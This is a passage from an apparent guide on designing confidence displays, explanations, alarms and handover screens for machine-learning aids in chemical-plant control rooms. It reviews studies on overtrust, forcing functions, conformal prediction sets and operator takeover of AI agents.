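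Asking the model for its confidence helps only a little. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested language models that placed pieces in a joint task with a partner, and measured how well the models' elicited uncertainty separated wrong placements from right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.66. Flagging every placement with above-median uncertainty would have caught 57–68% of the wrong ones but also flagged 41–48% of the right ones.

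*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's prose with its probabilities. In one experiment, 100 university students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel from eight options. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. The researchers measured *error recovery*, the share of wrong AI answers that students replaced with the correct one, which is harder than just rejecting a wrong answer.

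Recovery was 16.2% for students who read a written explanation and 37.5% for those who saw the probability of each possible answer. This is only tentative evidence for showing probabilities, because each group had just 20 students and the differences across the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

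When 80 students answered written logic questions, the order reversed, with recovery at 47.5% for prose and 35.0% for probabilities. This time the differences across conditions were significant. The model had often given a wrong answer a very high probability, so students got little warning from the probabilities. They could also compare a written argument more directly with a written question than with a pattern of shapes.

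Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy in the puzzle experiment would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its two highest probabilities were far apart, and the student's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so it needs a new test, but a diagnosis aid could sensibly use the gap between the probabilities of the two leading faults when it assigns a band.

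When a control room uses a language-model assistant, it is safest for ordinary software to replace phrases like "almost certainly" with a confidence band whose accuracy the developer has measured. The assistant can then focus on presenting evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

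### Sets of possible answers

Instead of attaching a number to one diagnosis, the display can list every diagnosis that remains reasonably likely. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing the list so that it contains the true answer with a frequency set in advance, such as 90%. The simplest version works like this:

1. Take past faults with known causes that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
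2. For each, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true cause. A large result means the model was badly surprised.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new fault, list every cause with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

If the model's confidence were 63% for a supply failure, 23% for a blocked pipe and 14% for a failed controller, the list would read "Supply failure or blocked pipe". At 95%, the supply failure would appear alone. A longer list therefore shows that the model is less confident and includes the other faults the operator should consider.

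Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. People were more accurate with conformal sets, which vary in length, than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The trial shows that varying the length helps, but control-room designers would also need to know how a list compares with a single diagnosis shown with the evidence against it.

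The 90% is an average over all faults, and it holds only while new faults resemble past ones. If five of every 100 faults are blocked pipes, the lists could omit the true cause every time a pipe is blocked and still meet the target. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), which deals with such rare categories, simulates an expert and a guesser. The expert can verify each option and so succeeds whenever the right answer is on the list, while the guesser picks at random and does worse as the list grows. Operators with a good independent way to check each cause are closer to the expert, so for them the main drawback of including rare but dangerous faults is the extra time spent checking.

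*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined, because the guarantee covers the set as a whole and doesn't specify how to choose within it. In the plant, the display can tell operators which reading distinguishes the possible causes: "Supply failure or blocked pipe. A low supply-line gauge means supply failure. A normal gauge means blocked pipe." Operators have time to consider two causes. If the set grows to five, it would be more useful to display "Cause unclear" and the emergency action.

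### Choosing bands and giving each an action

The designer should first identify the different actions operators can take, then create one confidence band for each. Operators can act on the nitrogen diagnosis at once or check the gauge first, so two bands are enough. A third band with no separate action would only give them more to read.

If operators rejected everything in the low band instead of accepting all 200 recommendations, they would avoid 21 errors but discard 29 right answers, and nine errors would remain in the high band. By the threshold formula, this is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong diagnosis does at least 29/21, or about 1.4, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Checking the low band is better if a check exists. In the last row below, a hypothetical gauge check catches 18 of the 21 wrong recommendations and rejects two of the 29 right ones.

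| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators without a confidence display | 153 | 18 | 90% | 40% |
| Accept high band, reject low band | 141 | 9 | 83% | 70% |
| Accept high band, check low band | 168 | 12 | 99% | 60% |

Fifty 30-second checks take 25 minutes a month. Checking all 200 would take 100 minutes and could also expose some of the nine confident errors, so a plant where a wrong diagnosis has severe consequences might drop the bands and require the check every time.

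The boundary between confidence bands should depend on the output. When the aid recommends reducing the reactor feed during a loss of cooling, rejecting correct advice is worse than accepting wrong advice. If it is nine times as harmful, operators should follow the advice whenever it is more than 10% likely to be right. A "low confidence" label on advice that is 58% likely to be right would push them towards rejecting it. A message such as "Reduce feed now. Cause uncertain." would show the doubt about the diagnosis without weakening the advice.

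A month of data is too little to set a boundary between confidence bands. The low band was right 29 times out of 50, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 71%, and the designer can't yet tell whether it is above 50%. The developer should use several hundred simulated and recorded faults, and count the results separately for each output and for conditions such as frost.

The display should tell the operator what to do instead of showing a confidence label. "Check supply-line gauge before starting backup" takes little longer to read than "Confidence: low (60%)", and the operator doesn't have to remember what to do at 60%. The percentage can go in the second layer. When confidence is in the high band, the message should still show the gauge reading, so that an operator about to start the backup can quickly see whether the reading conflicts with the model's output.

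## Preventing overtrust

Operators may not look at the gauge reading even when it appears beside every diagnosis. In the invented plant, they accept 18 of the aid's 30 wrong recommendations each month, and a better layout won't help much if they have stopped checking. A plant can also change the steps operators take before accepting advice, the training they practise and the feedback they get on their own decisions. These measures all take time, and some make operators reject more correct advice.

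### Why operators stop checking

Overreliance usually begins when the aid performs well. Its high-confidence recommendations are right 94% of the time, so any 20 have a 29% chance of all being right. When every check confirms the aid's diagnosis, skipping the next one starts to seem reasonable. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit framework, a busy shift raises the effort of checking, and a long run of correct advice lowers the benefit an operator expects from checking.

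Explanations can increase overtrust. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. An explanation can then increase trust whatever it contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style or its citations as signs of accuracy. An operator who has seen a line like "valve open, no flow" under every diagnosis for six months may come to take it as a sign of accuracy too, without checking it against the instruments.

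The order of information also matters because people tend to give too much weight to what they see first, a bias called *anchoring*. An operator who reads "supply failure" before looking at the plant may search for readings that fit a supply failure and never consider the controller as the cause.

### Pathologists who overturned their own correct answers

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and often substantially wrong on the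 others.

Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%, an expert who had initially been right switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, the AI's correct advice led the expert to fix a mistake.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with the AI. It would be higher as a share of only the cases where this error was possible, those in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have occurred only because people's estimates vary slightly when made two weeks apart.

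The AI also made the experts more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at this average would miss that the experts had changed more classifications from correct to incorrect after wrong advice than from incorrect to correct after right advice.

A statistical model of the final estimates gave the expert's original figure a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. Weighting the two almost equally is reasonable if the AI is as good as the expert. But if the expert's own estimate is 20%, which is correct, and the AI's is 40%, moving 44% of the way towards the AI gives about 29%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. The experts moved towards the AI even when its estimate was worse than their own, although not as far.

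Reversals were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 each, but the errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues didn't test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. Across all the images, they found that experts relied on the AI significantly more under time pressure. The earlier research they review has mixed results.

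More experienced participants relied on the AI less, so overtrust is probably most concerning among newer operators. The size of the effect may differ in a control room, because an operator diagnosing a fault can't choose an answer halfway between a supply failure and a controller failure.

### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think about it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with AI advice in a study of 199 online participants. From pictures of meals, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

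Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with its confidence. Others gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

| | Immediate explanation | Forcing design | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
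| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. On a stricter measure that also required choosing the right replacement, the fall in overreliance was small and not statistically significant.

The last row of the table is relevant to disuse because people with a forcing design did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall. They must therefore have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing that people relied less on correct advice.

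People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, although the difference in average preference was not significant (3.6 out of 5 for the forcing designs, compared with 3.8). People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most from the forcing designs but clearly preferred the simpler ones. A plant that chooses its display by a satisfaction survey could therefore reject the version that helps operators catch the most errors.

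Forcing methods don't always reduce overtrust. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

### Recording a judgement first

Asking operators to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's should prevent anchoring. It also leaves a record of where operator and model disagreed. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

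Asking for a provisional judgement before showing the AI's advice may lead to disuse, according to the best test with professionals. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who saw an AI's findings either from the start or after making a provisional judgement. Those who made a judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. They didn't take longer over the task.

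This method suits decisions that allow hours or days, such as when to repair a pump. But a message reading "Methanol pump likely to fail" reveals the model's prediction. The plant could instead ask the maintenance engineer to review the pump's vibration trend, without saying why, and make the same request for a few pumps that the model considers healthy. The engineer would record a view and then see the prediction.

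The nitrogen diagnosis leaves operators about 20 seconds for reading, and recording a diagnosis could take all of that time. They can practise recording diagnoses on a simulator, where it takes up only training time.

### Delaying the advice, or waiting for a request

A delay gives people time to form their own idea, which they can then compare with the AI's. The 30-second delay that Buçinca and colleagues used would take up a quarter of the two minutes available for the nitrogen decision in a control room. A fixed delay therefore suits only outputs that nobody needs urgently, and even then it wastes time if the operator spends it looking at something else.

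Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving advice on request, so that experienced operators can work unaided when they want to and protect their skills. But operators who are confidently wrong have no reason to ask. To reduce this risk, warnings should always appear automatically. A plant could, for example, let operators request advice while planning a start-up but have the software warn them if their plan conflicts with a safety limit.

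### Asking for a reason or a check

A display can require operators to answer a question before they accept a recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues propose questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. An experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) on AI-assisted writing suggests that the choice of question matters.

In that experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no such instructions.

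The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and the what-if group most often. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. In fact, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the odds of correctly judging a plan were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions prompt the most effective, but their results don't support this. Participants rated the combined prompts as the most helpful, although combining them brought no measurable gain over using either one alone.

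Little of this transfers directly to responding to an alarm, because the participants reviewed hundreds of words of text without a process deteriorating in front of them. The closest match in a plant is an automated agent's start-up plan, which the crew could examine before the agent begins. Asking what assumptions lie behind a step might reveal that the plan depends on a valve being open when a maintenance crew has closed it.

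For a diagnosis, asking the operator a factual question is probably better than inviting them to reflect. The software can compare the instrument readings, so the question should cover only what it can't read. For example, "Has anyone isolated the nitrogen line?" takes a few seconds to answer and could expose a mistake that no sensor would reveal. Ticking a box marked "I have checked this diagnosis" provides no information that would help find a mistake.

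### Telling operators how they rely on the aid

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that a more transparent display helped people use automated advice more accurately, but messages responding to inappropriate trust did not. Participants accepted or rejected advice about uninhabited vehicles, and when their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The more transparent display also shortened decisions and reduced reported workload.

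An operator's work is more like accepting or rejecting advice than editing a draft, so this result deserves more weight in a control room than the writing experiment does. But it concerns only one kind of feedback. A reminder to check carefully doesn't identify which reading to check, and a general warning during an alarm would give operators more to read for no clear benefit.

More specific feedback after the shift may work better, although this experiment didn't test it. For example, a monthly review could show an operator that they accepted six wrong diagnoses and that the supply-line gauge contradicted four of them. The plant can prepare this review only after maintenance has confirmed the causes.

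Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for signs of declining attention, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or operators who disagree less and less. These signs are ambiguous, because an operator will also disagree less if the aid has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Operators who know that managers count rejections can reject a few more, which would spoil the measure without catching any errors.

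### Training on known failures and planting errors

Training can teach operators which mistakes to expect from an aid. The nitrogen aid, for example, might misdiagnose a fault in a hard frost or when a flow sensor is stuck at zero. It might also mistake a blocked pipe for a supply failure, which an operator could catch by reading the gauge. Seeing each of these cases on a simulator teaches operators what to look for, which a general warning about AI errors can't do.

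Evidence from medicine on whether training reduces diagnostic errors is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases after learning about common errors of judgement and how to counter them. In another study, training medical students in forcing strategies didn't reduce their errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. These studies concern errors in people's own thinking, so teaching operators about a particular model's faults might work better or worse.

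Training sessions should include plenty of correct diagnoses from the aid. If it is wrong in every exercise, operators may learn to reject all its diagnoses. The plant also has to update the exercises whenever the supplier changes the model, because a new version may fail in different ways.

Trainers can test whether the training has lasted by planting a diagnosis they know is wrong among ordinary ones and checking whether the operator catches it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors can also help distinguish between the two explanations for why operators disagree with the aid less often. If operators reject fewer diagnoses but still catch the planted errors, the aid has probably improved.

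Trainers should not plant a false nitrogen diagnosis in a running plant, because an operator might act on it or might later dismiss a real failure as another test. Simulators and replays of past shifts avoid both dangers. Twenty planted errors are far too few for grading an individual operator, since one who catches eight of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 22% to 61%. Pooled results for a whole crew are more informative.

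### Delay, routine clicks and disuse

Forced checks can do harm in an emergency. During the loss of cooling, making the operator answer a question before reducing the reactor feed would delay the action that protects the plant. Forced checks belong before actions that are hard to reverse and can safely wait.

In the nitrogen case, the operator can check the diagnosis after acting. The backup takes three minutes to start, so the display could let the operator start it immediately and then prompt them to check whether anyone has isolated the line. A wrong diagnosis would still waste time, but the operator might discover it within those three minutes.

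Repeated checks also lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call *approval fatigue*, in which people who oversee AI agents see so many requests for permission that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Adding another confirmation box to a control room already full of alarms would probably have the same result. Mitchell and colleagues propose leaving routine checks to software, setting limits within which an agent can act without asking, and grouping related actions into one review. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision.

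Disuse is harder to avoid, because any step that makes people more sceptical may also make them reject good advice. Forcing is therefore worth trying only where accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a correct one, so it should not be used for the advice to reduce the reactor feed.

None of these experiments used control-room operators, and none followed people through months of work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), much of the empirical research on overseeing AI has similar limits, because it consists of controlled studies in which people verify outputs in artificial tasks. Before installing a forcing step, a plant should therefore try it on its own simulator.

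### What checking costs

The 30-second gauge check tests a single reading. In a full check, which takes four minutes in this example, someone diagnoses the fault from scratch. A full check can't come before an urgent action, but it can come before a repair or after an emergency, when it may still prevent the same mistake on the next shift.

Each month, the low confidence band holds 50 recommendations, with 21 errors, and the high band 150, with nine. The plant could check all of them, only the low band, or the low band plus a random third of the high band:

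| What the plant checks | Checks | Minutes a month | Errors it can expose | Minutes per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 800 | 30 | 27 |
| Low band | 50 | 200 | up to 21 | 10 |
| Low band and a random third of the high band | 100 | 400 | about 24 | 17 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that a full check always finds the error. The low band is clearly the place to start. Adding the random third doubles the time and exposes only about three more errors, at 67 minutes per additional error. If the only aim were to catch errors, this would make sense only where accepting a wrong diagnosis harms the plant more than losing about an hour of someone's time, which could easily be the case in a chemical plant.

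Random checks also show whether diagnoses in the high band are still accurate enough to be there. If the plant never checks confident diagnoses, it may not notice that a new model version or a worn sensor has made them less accurate. One month of random checks is too little to tell, because three errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate from 2% to 16%. After six months at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 4–9%.

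The confident diagnoses to be checked have to be selected at random. If operators choose them, they will probably pick those that already look odd, and the results won't show how often the ordinary-looking ones are wrong.

### Losing the ability to check

A full check depends on the skill of the person doing it. Mitchell and colleagues discuss an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that developers should treat the mental demands of supervision as seriously as the AI's capabilities, and that organisations must share the work of meeting those demands.

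Skill loss would also worsen the other causes of overreliance. As operators get out of practice, their own diagnoses take longer and are more likely to be wrong, so they have even less reason to check the AI's.

This is plausible, but the paper's evidence is indirect. It includes reports from software developers who struggle to stay attentive, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows how quickly a trained operator forgets how to diagnose a failed nitrogen supply. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that are much harder to follow as they happen. This reply is fair for agents but weaker for an aid that only offers a diagnosis.

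Explanations also become less useful as skills decline, because operators can't check reasons they no longer understand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, regular practice without the AI, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. They also advise against targets that reward quick approvals. Praising operators for following the aid is likely to discourage them from questioning it.

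Retraining the aid on operators' decisions can also harm the model, because it treats every accepted diagnosis as correct and every rejected one as wrong. In the invented plant, 18 of the 171 accepted recommendations are wrong and 17 of the 29 rejected ones are right, so more than half of the rejections would be mislabelled. Less attentive operators would make the training data even worse. The supplier should therefore retrain the aid only on causes that the maintenance crew has confirmed.

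Operators can practice unaided during the 400 minutes already set aside for the 100 monthly checks. The plant can hide the aid's answer until the operator doing the check has recorded a diagnosis, which also prevents anchoring. The plant has to rotate the checks among all its operators, because giving them to one specialist would leave everyone else out of practice.

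## Fitting explanations into alarms, workload and takeover of control

A machine-learning aid is usually added to a control room that already has alarms, written procedures and fixed meanings for colours. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic power-grid operators, who considered automation essential but worried about its reliability. Past experience of too many tools and outdated systems contributed to their hesitation. A designer therefore has to ask what the new display would duplicate or contradict, as well as what it would add.

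### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

Suppose a plant uses a learned model as an alarm in its own right. The model checks the nitrogen supply every five minutes, or about 100,000 times a year, and a fault is present in 50 of those checks. It detects 96% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of the healthy checks:

true alarms = 50 × 0.96 = 48

false alarms = 99,950 × 0.005 ≈ 500

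share of alarms that are real = 48 / (48 + 500) ≈ 9%

With this model, the operator hears more than ten false alarms for every real one. If the display explains each alarm, the operator also reads about 500 reasons a year for faults that don't exist. A supplier could still truthfully call the model 99.5% accurate, because it gives the right answer in about 99,500 of the 100,000 checks, but a model that never sounded an alarm would score 99.95%.

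Making the model more sensitive usually makes this worse. If it caught 98% of the faults but had a 1% false alarm rate, it would find one more fault and give 500 more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the same trade-off in aviation, where well over half the alarms from some systems that detect conflicts between aircraft may be false.

Operators respond to alarms that are often false by ignoring them or by checking every one. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that ignoring them harms safety, while checking them all takes time from other work. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, they note that research had not confirmed that an alarm's reliability affects people's responses through their trust in it. A plant would probably achieve more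 by reducing false alarms than by trying to persuade operators to take alarms seriously.

One way to do this is to run the model only after a conventional alarm has sounded, when a fault is much more likely. Suppose half of 100 low-pressure alarms come from a failed nitrogen supply, and the model identifies 48 of these 50. The other 50 involve faults that look similar, so suppose it wrongly reports a supply failure in 10 of them (20%), 40 times its usual false alarm rate. Even then, 48 of its 58 reports (83%) are right. So a diagnosis aid can be right most of the time even though an alarm built on the same model is usually wrong.

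The plant gives up early warning in exchange. For a failing pump, where early warning is the whole purpose, it needs another approach.

### Grading alarms by likelihood

A *likelihood alarm* indicates how likely a fault is, for example by distinguishing "possible" from "probable", rather than only sounding or staying silent.

Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while people also worked on a second task, with and without the option of checking an alarm against other information. Graded alarms have done better under such conditions. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey then examined how much performance depends on the mix of grades and the effort of checking.

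The mix matters a great deal in a plant. Suppose the designer splits the 548 alarms with a stricter threshold:

| Grade | Real | False | Share real | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable fault | 40 | 10 | 80% | An alarm |
| Possible fault | 8 | 490 | 1.6% | An entry in a silent list |

The operator now hears roughly one alarm a week, and four out of five are real. Eight real faults go to the silent list, where people may miss them, so the conventional low-pressure alarm has to remain as a backup. The designer also has to test these proportions on the plant's own data, as with any confidence display.

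*Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, supports keeping the lower grade silent. It says that every alarm should have a clearly defined operator response, and that a signal without one should not be an alarm. "Possible fault, 1.6% likely" has no sensible immediate response, so it does not qualify.

### Alarm floods

A single fault can also set off dozens of true alarms. If a reactor's cooling fails, for example, the reactor heats up, pressures and flows change downstream, and each measurement crosses its limit. Explaining every alarm separately would add dozens of messages to a screen the operator already can't keep up with.

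One message for the whole group would be more useful, such as "Loss of cooling explains 14 of 16 alarms. Not explained: nitrogen flow low, absorber level high." The two unexplained alarms deserve the most attention because they may come from a second fault. The other 14 should stay in the alarm list, since the software may have grouped them wrongly.

Operators may still find it hard to concentrate on one problem. In the formaldehyde simulation, a supervisor told participants to deal only with the reactor alarm during the loss of cooling, but none of them dealt with it exclusively (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). An AI message with the same advice would probably work no better while the other alarms kept flashing.

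### Paper, on-screen and AI procedures

That simulation was part of an experiment on how to guide operators through a fault. Its 92 participants worked in four groups:

| Group | Alarms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | Paper procedures |
| 2 | Prioritised by colour | Paper procedures |
| 3 | Prioritised by colour | On-screen procedures |
| 4 | Prioritised by colour | On-screen procedures and AI suggestions |

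After an hour of training, each person handled three faults in a plant with 80 possible alarms. During each fault, the researchers asked them what was happening and what they expected next. The researchers also gave them questionnaires on workload and situation awareness, and recorded their eye movements and heart rate.

The group without prioritised alarms took longest to react and respond. Its members opened more screens than necessary, acknowledged more alarms, and sometimes tried the wrong procedure before finding the right one. Prioritising the alarms therefore seems to have helped considerably, and it needs no machine learning. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support highest, by a small margin.

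Several participants didn't notice the AI suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when they didn't have enough time to work through a procedure. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then gave up on the AI. These observations don't compare the groups statistically, so they can't show whether the AI made people faster or safer overall.

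Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the suggestions until operators ask for them and encouraging operators to use their own judgement first. This would reduce anchoring, but it wouldn't remove the duplication, and an operator who asks only when time is running out has little chance to check the suggestion.

The AI might do better to point to the approved procedure than to write its own version. For example, it could open the low-pressure procedure at "Switch to backup supply" and highlight that step. If the AI's advice differs from the procedure, the display should show the difference, and the procedure should normally take precedence because people have reviewed it in advance.

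Small inconsistencies caused trouble too. Amazu and colleagues advise using the same names and number of decimal places in procedures and on displays, and giving an exact time instead of instructions such as "monitor for a while". One participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window, because the "Close" and "Emergency Shutdown" buttons were both blue. The designers had made the emergency button blue after an earlier colour clash led someone to press it by mistake.

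### Interfaces that rearrange themselves

Generative AI can compose parts of a display to suit the situation. For the University of Gothenburg master's thesis *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight operators about this idea. The study focused mainly on oil and gas, although at least one operator worked in another process industry.

They saw uses for AI that found the likely cause of a fault or retrieved records of earlier ones. They were much less keen on a display that changed with the context. One compared it to someone moving the folders on a computer desktop. Another thought an adaptive display would itself need watching and would be worth having only if it took other work away.

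Öberg combined the interviews with a literature review to produce six principles:

| Principle | What it means on the screen |
|---|---|
| Keep the layout stable | Content changes only inside set areas, and nothing else moves |
| Use emphasis sparingly | Strong colours mark deviations and alarms; AI suggestions look different from alarms |
| Add context to alarms | The alarm list stays in place, with related readings, past cases and possible actions available |
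| Connect information over time | The display brings together slow trends, earlier actions and a summary for the next shift |
| Adapt less under pressure | Changes are fewest when time is short or the system is uncertain |
| Keep the operator in charge | The display gives the reason for a change, and the operator can override or ignore it |

Stable layout and operator authority matter most. An experienced operator knows where the tank pressure always appears and can check it at a glance, but loses that advantage if software moves it. The fifth principle is also valuable because designers may be most tempted to rearrange the screen in an emergency, when operators have the least time to find things again.

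However, the principle on emphasis needs a limit because it lets the software filter information as well as highlight it. As with layered detail, the software should never hide a contrary reading.

Öberg's test of the principles was very limited. Six designers had ten minutes to choose among three of the six principles and sketch a display. Four worked only with the alarm principle. The designers found the principles clear, but no operator used the results, and the illustrations in the thesis are static pictures. The support for a stable layout comes mainly from what operators said and from established control-room practice. The last three principles have not been tested.

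### What the operator needs to see when taking over

When a system acts as well as advises, the operator may have to take over partway through. The display then has to show who controls what, what the system has done, what it will do next, how much time is left, and how to stop or correct it. In this invented example, an agent is reducing the reactor feed during a loss of cooling:

| Question | Text on the screen |
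|---|---|
| Current mode | "AI controls reactor feed. Operator controls all other equipment." |
| Already done | "14:10 Feed reduced from 100% to 60%." |
| Next action | "14:16 Reduce to 50% if reactor is still warming." |
| Time left | "Temperature limit in 9 minutes at present feed." |
| Stop or correct | Buttons: "Hold feed at 60%", "Take over feed" |

The record of past actions affects how the operator interprets the rest of the display. If the reactor stops warming, an operator who doesn't know that the feed was cut may conclude that cooling has returned and raise the feed again. The buttons should also be labeled with what they do, because "Stop" could mean freezing the feed, giving the operator control or shutting down the reactor.

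A display cannot make up for an operator taking over too late. ONR advises against expecting people to respond rapidly when an AI system fails, because they need time to work out what is happening. The agent should therefore leave the plant in a state that will stay safe for several minutes.

ONR also advises against arrangements like the plant's, where the valve opens 30 seconds after an announcement unless the operator vetoes it. Where an assistive system could affect nuclear safety, ONR wants the operator to start or confirm each recommended action. This advice isn't binding on a formaldehyde plant, but its operators could just as easily miss the veto period.

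### Accepting a handover or having it imposed

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and forced handovers with 24 US Army aviators. In a simple desktop simulation, each aviator had to simultaneously respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and balance fuel between tanks. Software estimated the aviator's workload and shifted tasks between the aviator and the automation to keep it within limits.

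With voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handovers, the software made the change. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations, and the simulation froze at intervals for questions about what was happening.

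| | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of current readings (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection of what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Pilots understood the situation better and handled radio calls better when they controlled the handovers. Their better understanding may partly reflect a comprehension question that asked which tasks the software had automated, since people are more likely to remember a switch they pressed themselves. Still, someone taking over control needs to know which tasks are automated. Pilots' perception of current readings was slightly worse with voluntary handovers.

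The findings on transparency are harder to accept because the conclusions conflict with the published averages, so one or the other must contain an error. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the extra panel increased workload and harmed multitasking and projection, and they recommend leaving such panels off by default. But in their averages, projection and multitasking were better with the panel, and reported workload hardly differed. Only comprehension was lower with the panel, mainly when handovers were forced.

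The panel also explained the aviator's estimated workload rather than the automation's next action, so the study is not a good reason to remove the lines in the reactor example. Its conclusion on handovers is safer to use because the averages and the text agree. A plant should let operators accept or decline a handover when there is time, and force one only in an emergency. Vogl and colleagues want forced handovers to come with a clear justification and a quick way to reverse them.

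### Interrupting a system without switching it off

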